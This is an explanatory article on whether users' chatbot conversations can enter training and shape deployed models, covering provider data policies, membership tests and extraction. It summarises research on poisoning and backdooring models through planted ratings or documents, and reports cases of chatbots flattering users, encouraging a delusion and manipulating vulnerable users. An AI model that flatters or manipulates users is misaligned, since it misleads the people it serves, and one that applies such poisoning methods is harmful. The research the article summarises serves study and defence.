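# Verifying Whether a User's Conversations Shaped a Deployed AI Model

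## How a conversation can reach a model, and what "shaped" can mean

Companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), train their models partly on users' conversations, each under its own rules on consent. Some users suspect that a chatbot has learned their private details. Others hope that an idea they worked out in a chat has changed how the chatbot answers everyone. Both are hard to check, because a conversation can enter training by several routes, most of which the user can't see, and because "it shaped the model" can mean at least four things.

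### What training does to a model

A chatbot runs on a large language model. The model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. The procedure works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

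Training sets the model's parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer trains the model on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. After each batch, the developer adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the actual next tokens more probable. Each adjustment is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the average of −log(probability) over the actual next tokens, and η is a small step size. A conversation that enters training this way contributes a few terms to the average in one batch, or in several batches if the developer uses it more than once.

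Pre-training produces a text predictor, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with example answers, in which the developer pairs a prompt with a good reply and applies the same kind of update as in pre-training. Developers often compute that update on the reply alone, so a user's message in the training set serves only as context, and the model isn't trained to reproduce it.

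The next stage is preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or other models rated higher. One common method uses a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the reward model so that 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) matches the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The chatbot's model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training adjusts the chatbot model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A rater's opinion of one conversation can therefore affect the chatbot even if the chatbot's own model never trained on that conversation.

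Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains to users that models do not store text like a database and cannot consult their training data after training. This describes the mechanism correctly, but it does not rule out memorisation, since training sometimes sets the parameters so that the model can reproduce a passage it trained on.

### Memory and the current chat are something else

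A chatbot that brings up a user's dog by name has usually not learned the name in the sense above. Within one chat, the software resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one, so the dog's name is in the input. Many products also have a memory feature that works across chats by keeping notes about the user or searching past chats, then adding the relevant text to the input. Neither method changes the model's parameters, and the user's text isn't added to the input when a stranger talks to the same model.

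OpenAI has one setting for memory, which controls how ChatGPT personalises its replies, and another for whether conversations can be used in training, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Google lets eligible users read and edit a memory summary, which they can also see by asking Gemini what it knows about them. OpenAI's temporary chats stay out of the history and out of training, but they can still draw on existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off at the start. If someone uses a temporary chat to test whether the model itself knows about them, the replies may only reflect those memories.

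### What the companies' rules allow

Suppose a user works with a chatbot to invent a tie-break for a chess club and calls it the heron rule. Whether the rule can reach a model's training data depends first on a setting.

OpenAI may train on content from its services for individuals unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Anthropic makes users choose and, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, trains on chats from consumer accounts whose owners have allowed it. The news article *Anthropic Privacy Update* gave existing users until 28 September 2025 to decide, with data stored for up to five years for those who agreed.

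Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the "Keep activity" setting controls both whether chats are saved in the user's activity and whether Google trains models on them. Turning it off also makes some connected apps unavailable, so users give up more by opting out than they do at the other two companies.

Most business customers' conversations are excluded from training by default. OpenAI does not train on content from its business products or its API (the interface through which other software calls the model) unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic has a similar default for its commercial products.

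An opt-out has exceptions, and feedback is the easiest to trigger by accident. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. Anthropic likewise stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. This applies to its commercial products too, although an organisation's owner can disable the buttons. Google collects more than the rated conversation when a user with Keep activity off submits feedback. It takes the last 24 hours of that user's chats, including any uploads and data from connected apps. A user who rates a reply about the weather could therefore also send the provider the heron rule.

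Anyone arguing from these rules needs the version in force on the day of the chat. A copy of the training page that OpenAI dated 13 March 2026 lacks the passage on feedback that later copies have. The practice may have been the same, but a reader of that page would not have learned about it from the page.

The remaining exceptions are narrower:

- Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, including to train models for its Safeguards team. Such a conversation could be in the training data of a safety model and in no version of Claude that the public talks to.
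- OpenAI may use content from "Daybreak" sessions, part of a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive work, even when the general setting is off. The stated purpose is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.
- Google's Gemini settings do not control the processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

The timing of an opt-out also matters. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that turning the setting off stops future use of chats, including those already stored, but that the data stays in finished models and in training runs that have begun. OpenAI promises to keep "new conversations" out of training after an opt-out but is less clear about older ones.

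OpenAI states that it removes ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes them, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Deleting a chat doesn't remove anything from the parameters of a model that has already been trained on it. But it can remove the user's own dated copy, which may be the best evidence the user has.

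### From permitted text to training material

Even when a company has permission to use a conversation, a person or program still has to select it, and the companies disclose least about this step. Google says that human reviewers see "a subset of chats." In describing its process, OpenAI says that it retains certain data and takes steps to reduce personal information in its training datasets. It doesn't say how it selects conversations or what share it selects.

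Companies then de-identify the conversations, at least those that people will read. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers. These steps protect users but make it harder for anyone, perhaps including the company, to trace a training example back to its author.

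In April 2026, OpenAI released one of its tools, Privacy Filter, a small model that reads a text in a single pass and labels eight categories of information: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software can then mask them. OpenAI uses an adapted version internally. On a public test set of synthetic text, the released version found 98% of the personal items, and 94% of what it marked was personal. OpenAI has not published equivalent figures for real ChatGPT conversations.

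OpenAI (2026) describes substantial limits in the model card, the technical document released with the filter, and warns against treating it as a guarantee of anonymity. The filter can miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming customs, and may do worse on non-English text. In short texts, which offer little context, it can mask too little or too much. By design, it also tends to keep material that has no strong link to a person. In OpenAI's demonstration, the filter masks the names, launch date, file number and contact details in an email about a product launch, but leaves the rest, including the launch itself.

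A user's name is a poor marker for tracing a conversation, because the filter was built to remove it. The heron rule would probably survive, since it identifies nobody. A random-looking string might be removed, because the filter sometimes misclassifies harmless strings like it as passwords or keys.

### Who reads the conversations

In September 2026, 404 Media reported from leaked internal documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review some ChatGPT conversations after this stage (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The contractors on Project Lily, OpenAI's internal codename for the work, read real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate and criticise the replies. They do not see usernames. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of the user's memories above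 the prompt, which sometimes shows past uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can get past its filtering.

The contractors check whether a reply answers the prompt, and whether it is condescending, flattering, full of emojis or written in "AI-speak", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). The guidelines forbid replies where the chatbot poses as a person, such as by claiming to cook for a living. Contractors flag obvious errors but do not otherwise grade accuracy. One contractor said the instructions keep changing and often conflict.

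So if a rating of the heron conversation did reach a model, it would mostly teach the model about tone, and little about the merits of the tie-break. Some ratings may not reach a model at all. Cox describes contractors training ChatGPT to flatter less, whereas Tech Times UK describes the work as evaluation, which could mean that some ratings only measure how well a model is doing.

Companies other than OpenAI also use human review. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it does so for users who have turned on the training setting. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* reproduced a Gemini notice that begins "Humans review some saved chats". A year earlier, contract workers for Meta described similar work and said that unredacted personal data was more common there than on projects for other companies (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing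 private information*).

If 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, seven days a week, they would read 350,000 a week. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and if each held only one conversation a week, contractors would read about one conversation in 2,600. The real share is likely smaller, since many people chat far more often. The number of contractors and their reading rate are guesses, and this rough estimate covers only human reading. Software can process vastly more conversations, and OpenAI does not publish how many go into training without a person reading them.

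### What a selected conversation can become

A conversation that gets through can serve in quite different ways.

A conversation can supply an example answer. Google's reviewers suggest better responses, which the company uses to improve its models' future responses. In the heron case, the model might train on the user's question and a reviewer's reply that the user never saw. A conversation can also supply a preference, if a rater compares two replies to the same message, or a reward signal, if a thumbs up or a contractor's score goes into a reward model, which then grades thousands of answers on unrelated subjects.

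A conversation can also become a test item. The developer runs several candidate models on the user's prompt and compares the results. This doesn't change any model's parameters, though the developer may choose which candidate to release partly based on such scores. Finally, the developer can use the conversation to generate synthetic data, by giving it to another model and asking for a hundred new conversations of the same type. Those might keep the heron rule as a theme without repeating any sentence of the original.

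The three companies' consumer help pages disclose the settings, the main exceptions, some retention periods, the removal of account identifiers and the existence of human review. A user can therefore often work out whether a company was allowed to train on a conversation. The pages do not show which of the uses above, if any, a given conversation was put to, so the user cannot learn from them whether the company trained on it, in what form, or for which version of the model.

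### Four claims that people confuse

The weakest claim is that a conversation was eligible, meaning that the rules and settings at the time allowed the company to train on it. A screenshot of the setting and a dated copy of the chat may be almost enough to prove this.

Membership is the claim that the text was in the model's training data. If the developer masked the names, shortened the chat or replaced the reply, somebody has to decide whether the altered version still counts. Since a company may train several models on different data, a membership claim is always about a particular model.

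Influence compares the model as it is with the model that the same training would have produced without the text. Write A for the training process, D for all the data, z for the conversation, and p(y | x; A(D)) for the probability that the finished model gives answer y to prompt x. The influence of z on that answer is then

log p(y | x; A(D)) − log p(y | x; A(D without z)).

The second term describes a model that normally does not exist. It is also slightly imprecise, because training involves chance, such as in the order of the data, and two runs on identical data give slightly different models. An influence smaller than that variation may be real, but nobody could detect it by comparing two models.

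Memorisation is the model's ability to reproduce the text or a recognisable part of it. A conversation can influence a model without being memorised, and training does not usually lead to memorisation, although many people picture it when they imagine their chat "inside" a model.

If a user presses thumbs down on a gushing reply and the rating helps to train a reward model, the next chatbot may flatter everyone slightly less. The conversation has then influenced the chatbot, but the chatbot cannot recite it because its own model never trained on the text. A conversation can also be a member of the training data and have very little influence. For example, a 1,000-token chat about mending a bicycle tyre makes up a billionth of a trillion-token training run, and thousands of other pages contain the same advice. Removing the chat would change the parameters very slightly, and the model's answers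 about tyres would very probably stay the same.

A conversation can influence a model without being a member of its training data. If the developer trains only on synthetic conversations that another model wrote from the heron chat, the trained model might still have been different had that chat never happened.

People who believe their idea changed a model face another difficulty, which is that others may have had the same idea. Suppose two hundred users independently proposed much the same tie-break. Removing any one of their conversations would leave the model's answer unchanged, so none had a noticeable influence alone, although together they may have had a lot. The definition is right for judging whether a single conversation made a difference, but whether the company benefited from people like them is a question about the whole group.

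### What an investigator can see

How much anyone can prove depends on their access. Through the chat window, a user sees only finished answers, which vary between attempts and may draw on memory, a web search or hidden instructions from the company. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which are much more informative because they show how likely each word of a given text was, including words the model would rarely produce by itself.

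An investigator who has the weights can compute those probabilities for any text, look at the model's internal activity and train the model further. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini hold the weights of those models and decide who else can access them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

The fullest access covers the training data and the records of how the company made and used them. An engineer with this access can check membership by searching the data for the conversation, provided that the text is still recognisable. To determine influence, the engineer would still have to retrain the model without the conversation, or estimate what retraining would have done.

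An investigator without access to the training data has to infer from the model's behaviour whether a text was in it, usually with a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the text. The investigator fixes a threshold in advance, then computes a score, such as the average log-probability the model gives to the words. If the score is above the threshold, the investigator rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the text was in the training data.

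The false positive rate is how often the test wrongly identifies a text as training data when the model did not train on it. To measure it, the investigator needs similar texts that the model certainly did not train on. A strict threshold keeps the rate low, but it also makes the test miss more texts that were in the training data. A score below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a text was absent, because the model may have trained on it with too little effect for the test to detect.

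Whether a false positive rate of 1% is low enough depends on how rarely conversations enter training. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 does, and that the test detects half of those. Among a million conversations, the test correctly flags 500 of the 1,000 that entered training and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000, so fewer than 5% of the positive results are correct. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, it wrongly flags about ten, and about 98% of the positive results are correct. The first case is the one to worry about for a user who picked out one chat because it felt familiar in the model's answers.

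Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training text above a random text that was not used. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing methods, but it averages over all texts, so it can mislead about any single one. A test that recognises one training text in ten with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. That is close to guessing, yet the test proves that the texts it recognises were used. Another test might reach 0.8 by scoring training texts somewhat higher on average, but never prove that a particular text was used, because an unused text could get any of the same scores.

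## Experiments on whether one person's input can change a model

Measuring a conversation's influence on a model requires comparing that model with a second one trained the same way but without the conversation. Researchers who control the training data can build both, and their experiments show that one person's input can change a model. In the clearest cases, though, that person (or a researcher playing the part) submitted the same message hundreds of times.

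### Ratings that taught a model a false fact

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write messages and rate the replies, not edit them. The user tried to make the model assert something false, such as that an invented animal exists. Preference tuning changes the probability of replies that the model already produces, so the user had to get the model to write the false claim some of the time and give those replies a thumbs up. The team tuned an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, 200 from this user and the rest from a public dataset.

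The original model picked the false statement over the true one 5% of the time. After tuning, it picked the false one 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker had worded the messages. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that monitored only such scores would have missed the effect.

The team also planted false financial headlines, varying the number of planted ratings from 10 to 1,000. The effect depended more on this number than on the planted share of the data, and it became statistically significant at 100 ratings. A later version of the paper, for the ICLR 2026 conference, reports a 73% success rate with 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. This figure conflicts with the 2025 text and deserves little weight. The model also picked the false headlines 34% of the time before any tuning.

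The later version adds open questions, where the model has to answer in its own words. They went much worse for the attacker.

| What the team planted | False or insecure answers, multiple choice | Same, open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact, 200 of 2,000 ratings | 51% or 65% | No clear effect |
| Invented fact, 5,000 of 10,000 ratings | Not reported | 16% |
| Insecure coding habit, 200 of 2,000 ratings | 53% | 60% |
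| Invented fact, 200 of 2,000 ratings, another tuning method | 11% | 5% |
| Invented fact, with the researchers writing the training examples | 97% | 93% |

People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the right-hand column is more relevant to whether ChatGPT has learned the heron rule. At ordinary doses, the model went back to its old answer about the invented animal. It adopted the coding habit easily, which Hillel and colleagues suggest is because it already wrote such code at times. Strengthening an existing tendency seems easier than adding a new concept.

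The other tuning method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of answers instead of single ratings. The paper describes its effects as comparable, but this overstates the similarity, given the fall from at least 51% to 11%.

In the table's last row, the researchers paired the question with the false answer themselves, and the model learned it almost perfectly. So preference tuning can teach a new fact, but the attacker was limited by having to work through a chat window. A company that wrote example answers about the heron rule would not have that limitation.

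### How many planted documents it takes

Companies train on far more than 2,000 items, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred planted ones can still produce one kind of behaviour, the backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish.

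The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more ordinary text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The team found the same pattern when it planted examples in post-training data, where increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, and the team did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training.

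In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested how the amount of training data affects memorisation. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into training data up to 256 times each, and trained models of the same size on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, the model trained on more data memorised nearly every kind of text less well.

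The disagreement is more likely due to what else is in the training data than to model size. Nothing else in the data shows what should follow a made-up trigger phrase, so ordinary text does not weaken the planted pattern. An inserted biography is one of a great many similar ones, which can interfere with what the model learns from it. Most conversations are closer to the biography in this respect. Model size may still explain part of the disagreement, because larger models learn from fewer examples and Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and data together. But when they trained their two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, the attack worked about as well.

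### Traits passed on without visible signs

In those experiments, somebody who read the planted text could see what it taught. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that shows a reader no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

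If conversations had effects like this, nobody could find the influence by comparing the text with the model's answers. But the effect looks narrow. The student normally has to start from the same model as the teacher, so the signal is in text that a related model wrote. In a chat log, that would be the chatbot's replies, not what the user typed.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. When they trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. It also weakened when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a chat) differed between training and testing. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. These tests used open-weight models.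 Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect using OpenAI's training service for developers, but OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that diluting training data can, surprisingly, make its effect appear. They had a teacher model, told to answer in German, write 5,000 number lists for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The ordinary lists apparently gave the student the contrast it needed to connect German with the name.

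The team got a similar result with archaic bird names, where the planted text was visible. With 600 planted examples among 20,000 ordinary ones, one model answered Michael in a 19th-century manner 77% of the time, compared with 8% when there were only 100 planted examples. Other people's chats might therefore sharpen the effect of a distinctive group of conversations, but these experiments used far more planted examples than a single conversation would provide.

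### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of these experiments changed a chatbot that the public uses. User feedback helped change one in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in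 OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report a comparison with the same update without the feedback signal, so how much users' ratings contributed is unknown. It also did not identify any individual whose ratings mattered, and finding one would be surprising. A person whose thumbs up for a flattering reply went into that data belonged to a group that probably helped to change ChatGPT, but the update would almost certainly have come out the same without that one rating.

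The combined reactions of many users can be quite informative. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "love" reaction. The paper reports that these predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate across ten past updates of a chatbot.

### One ordinary user among millions

The companies do not publish the figures needed to work out exactly how much of this could be due to one ordinary user, so the calculation below combines the experimental results with invented numbers.

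The attacker's 200 planted ratings moved the model from 5% to 51%. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are easier to add than probabilities, and on that scale the model moved from −2.94 to 0.04, a shift of 2.98. If every rating contributed equally, each one moved the model by 0.015, enough to take 5% to 5.07%. To detect a gap of that size (at twice its standard error), an investigator would need about 750,000 answers from the model and as many from a copy trained without that rating. Even then, random variation between training runs would probably hide the gap.

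That was one rating among 2,000. If a company tuned its model on a million ratings, and the effect shrank in proportion to the rating's share of the data, one rating would raise 5% to about 5.00014%.

Souly and colleagues' result suggests that this may be too pessimistic, because the number of planted examples can matter more than their share. If their 250 documents are a rough threshold and the company selects one conversation in 1,000 for training, a user would need 250,000 conversations that all taught the same thing. At ten a day, that would take 68 years. If the company selected one in 20, perhaps because this user rated every reply, the user would need 5,000 conversations, which would take about 16 months. The threshold comes from a gibberish backdoor and probably differs for a chess rule.

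Real users are also much less consistent than attackers. The planted examples all pushed towards one target, which the researchers had chosen in advance and knew how to test for. A real user's chats might be about a tax form, a birthday poem and a rash, and may express contradictory preferences. The planted examples also went straight into the training data, whereas an ordinary chat first has to get through selection and de-identification. *LLM Hypnosis* is therefore good evidence that a determined person could change a model trained on unfiltered feedback, but very weak evidence that a particular person's chats have done so.

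### What could make one conversation matter more

Repetition is the factor with the best experimental support, although a single exposure can also have an effect. Wei and colleagues found that one copy of some test questions was enough to raise a model's accuracy on them. Their larger model gave measurably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages it had trained on four times, but a test of verbatim reproduction showed a difference only with 16 or more copies.

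When a text appears in training also affects how easily it can be extracted. In their smaller models, memorization of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while texts from the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout. Post-training comes last, so a chat used then may leave more of a trace than one used in pre-training, but these experiments covered only pre-training.

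The heron rule is rare, and no other text contradicts it. If a model could explain it, coincidence would be less likely than if the model gave advice about bicycle tyres. But the invented animal was just as rare and barely appeared in the model's open answers, while the insecure coding habit spread easily. The behaviours that feedback changes most easily may be ones that many other users could also have caused.

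Belonging to a rare group of users might give a person more influence on a model than expressing a rare idea. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* found that training on user feedback can produce manipulation aimed specifically at the most vulnerable users. If a model learns to treat a small group differently, the feedback that shapes this behavior presumably comes mostly from that group, so each member contributes a larger share of it than of the feedback overall.

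Selection can greatly raise a conversation's weight. A chat that becomes one of 10,000 example answers makes up a ten-thousandth of that set, even if the company passed over millions of others. But a good correction can easily fail to be selected. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort real users' corrective feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for example, would not apply to everyone who asked for the recipe. In cases where only the answer written with the feedback fixed the problem, a judge model preferred that answer 34% of the time when a strong model had written the answers, and 54% of the time when a weaker one had. A company that relied on such a judge would discard many useful corrections.

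One conversation could most plausibly have a large effect if the company turned it into many training examples. If a developer used the heron chat as a template for 300 synthetic conversations, the rule would appear in more training texts than the 250 that were enough for Souly and colleagues to plant their gibberish. Varying the wording would not necessarily weaken the effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced exact copies of biographies with paraphrases, their larger model got better at recalling facts from a name alone, at least when there were many versions.

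OpenAI has documented this kind of multiplication in a habit that its own training caused. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers with such creatures higher. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions. The habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI found many goblins among the example answers for a later model, GPT-5.5. It believes that reusing model-written answers as training data helped the habit spread. Users had also noticed the goblins, but OpenAI needed its access to the reward scores and training data to find the cause.

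## What a user can observe: resemblance, the model's own word, and reproduced text

Users who believe their conversation shaped a model usually point to the new version's output, which may contain a phrase they used, a claim that the model learned from them, or a passage they remember typing. Only a reproduced passage can come close to proof, and such passages are rare.

### Resemblance

Suppose the user who invented the heron rule asks a newly released model how a chess club should break ties, and it proposes much the same rule. Training on the user's chat would explain this, but so would several other things. The model may have learned the idea from a source that the user also read and has since forgotten. Other users may have proposed it. A memory feature may have added the old chat to the input. The question may also have suggested the answer, for example by asking which wading bird to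 name a tie-break after.

It is easy to overlook the chatbot itself as a cause of the resemblance. If it suggested the word "heron" in the original chat, a later model from the same company might suggest it again because it was trained on much of the same text, even if it wasn't trained on that chat. The user's copy of the chat shows whether the user or the chatbot used the word first.

Selective attention makes all of this worse, because a user reads hundreds of answers and remembers the one that sounded familiar. Suppose 9 million people, or 1% of ChatGPT's users, each have 20 pet phrases or ideas they would recognise. Suppose a new model that never trained on their chats has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using any given one in front of its author in the first month. About 1,800 people would then get a match by chance, and each would find it hard to believe it was luck, because their own odds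 were only 1 in 5,000. If training on chats caused another 20 matches, about 99% of all matches would still be coincidences.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how specific the match is. If the chance of a coincidental match were one in a billion per phrase, the same 9 million people could expect 0.18 such matches in total, and a single match would be worth investigating. The chance might be that low if a model produced the name of the heron rule along with several of its arbitrary details, but not if it only used a metaphor the user often uses.

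A user can test some of the rival explanations. They can write the phrase down before the new model comes out, then ask that model the same neutral question many times from an account with no memories. They can also ask a model released before the chat took place. If the older model produces the phrase about as often, the chat isn't needed to explain it. If the older model never produces it in 1,000 attempts and the new one produces it 300 times, something changed between the two, but the cause could be any of the other texts that entered training in the meantime. Finding no matches in 1,000 attempts also only shows that the older model's rate is probably below 0.3%, not that it is as low as one in a billion.

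### Asking the model

A model cannot look up its training data, and its weights don't record which text caused which change. When a user asks "Did you learn this from me?", the model produces a likely continuation of the conversation, as it does for any other question. It may have some general information about its training, because developers write example answers about a model's name and maker and the web has articles about earlier versions, but these sources would not normally cover one user's chat.

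After a long, friendly conversation, a model is more likely to say yes when a user asks whether their conversations shaped it. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed the transcript of a user whom ChatGPT had encouraged into a delusion. According to Longreads' summary, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told them that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory. A user who asks after spending an hour explaining the heron rule and its importance is therefore less likely to get a reliable answer.

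Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes a check for flattery that a user can adapt. An automated auditor presented a view, recorded the model's response, then rewound the conversation and presented the opposite view. A user can do the same in two new chats, asking in one whether the model learned the heron rule from its users and remarking in the other that it obviously did not. If the model agrees both times, its answer is worthless as evidence. If it gives the same answer both times, the answer is at least stable, though it may still be wrong.

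Models are poor at describing their own behaviour, which ought to be easier than tracing its causes. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models behaved in certain ways under different conditions, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushed back, and asked the models to predict those rates. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35). The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general, with a bias towards flattering descriptions.

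Other research is more favourable to self-report. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises a study by Betley and colleagues, who found that models can accurately describe behaviours they acquired through further training. It also cites work in which models trained to behave harmfully rated themselves as more harmful, then lowered the rating after corrective training. These findings may be compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar, who tested the ordinary habits of released models rather than models trained towards one strong tendency. Even an accurate self-report describes only what the model now does. A model trained on hundreds of heron examples might report that it likes the heron rule, but the report would not show whose chat the examples came from.

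A model's denial that it learns from conversations is no better as evidence than its claim that it does. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* argues that when a model denies having experiences, the denial may show only that its developer trained it to deny them. Similarly, if the developer had put a denial of learning from conversations in the example answers used for training, the model would repeat it whether or not it was true.

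A model's false statements about its training can still be evidence of what it trained on if they contain unusual enough details. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to instructions to protect the interests of "Jones Foods", a chicken producer supposedly involved in its training, and gave fictional technical details of how Anthropic trains its models. Jones Foods came from an invented scenario in an earlier Anthropic experiment. Because it had the training data, Anthropic could trace the statements to about 150,000 transcripts from that experiment. Researchers had published the transcripts, which then entered the new model's pre-training data without the instructions that explained the fiction. The name "Jones Foods" was therefore good evidence of what the model had trained on, even though its statements about that training were untrue.

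### Reproduced text

Extraction means trying to make a model output its training text. An investigator gives the model a short prompt, often many times, and compares the output with the text in question. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that a successful extraction can prove training, because a model that had never trained on a long passage would have a negligible chance of producing it. They argue that the usual statistical tests of membership in the training data cannot prove this.

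The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

If a model that never trained on a 50-token passage would give each token a probability of one in ten, the whole passage has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and no realistic number of attempts would produce it by luck. A stock phrase of 12 tokens at one in two each has a probability of about 1 in 4,000, so someone who asks often enough will see it. Length alone isn't enough to show that a model memorised a passage, because a model can write out long, predictable text, such as the numbers from 1 to 500, without having memorised anybody's chat.

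The passage must not appear in the prompt, the chatbot's saved memories of the user, or web search results. It must also have no other source, since a model that recites a poem the user once pasted into a chat almost certainly learned it elsewhere. And it should consist of words the user typed, not the chatbot's replies, because an ordinary request may lead a related model to write nearly the same reply again.

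In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted pre-training text from ChatGPT, a deployed chatbot, by making it repeat the word "poem" endlessly. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that ChatGPT stopped behaving like a chatbot after several hundred repetitions. User conversations are more likely to matter in post-training. The best evidence on extracting post-training data comes from open models whose developers have published that data.

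Chat models learn the special markers around each message mainly in post-training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They gave OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, only the markers that come before a user's first message, and the model wrote both a user's message and an answer. They repeated this a million times and compared each result with the closest of 939,000 post-training examples.

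The model had reproduced almost nothing by the usual measure, which counts how many characters differ. The team then used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team conservatively estimated that the character measure had missed at least nine tenths of the extractable data. In one case, the model produced a multiple-choice question about 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 whose similarity to a training example was 0.70 by characters, below the usual threshold of 0.9, but 0.99 by meaning.

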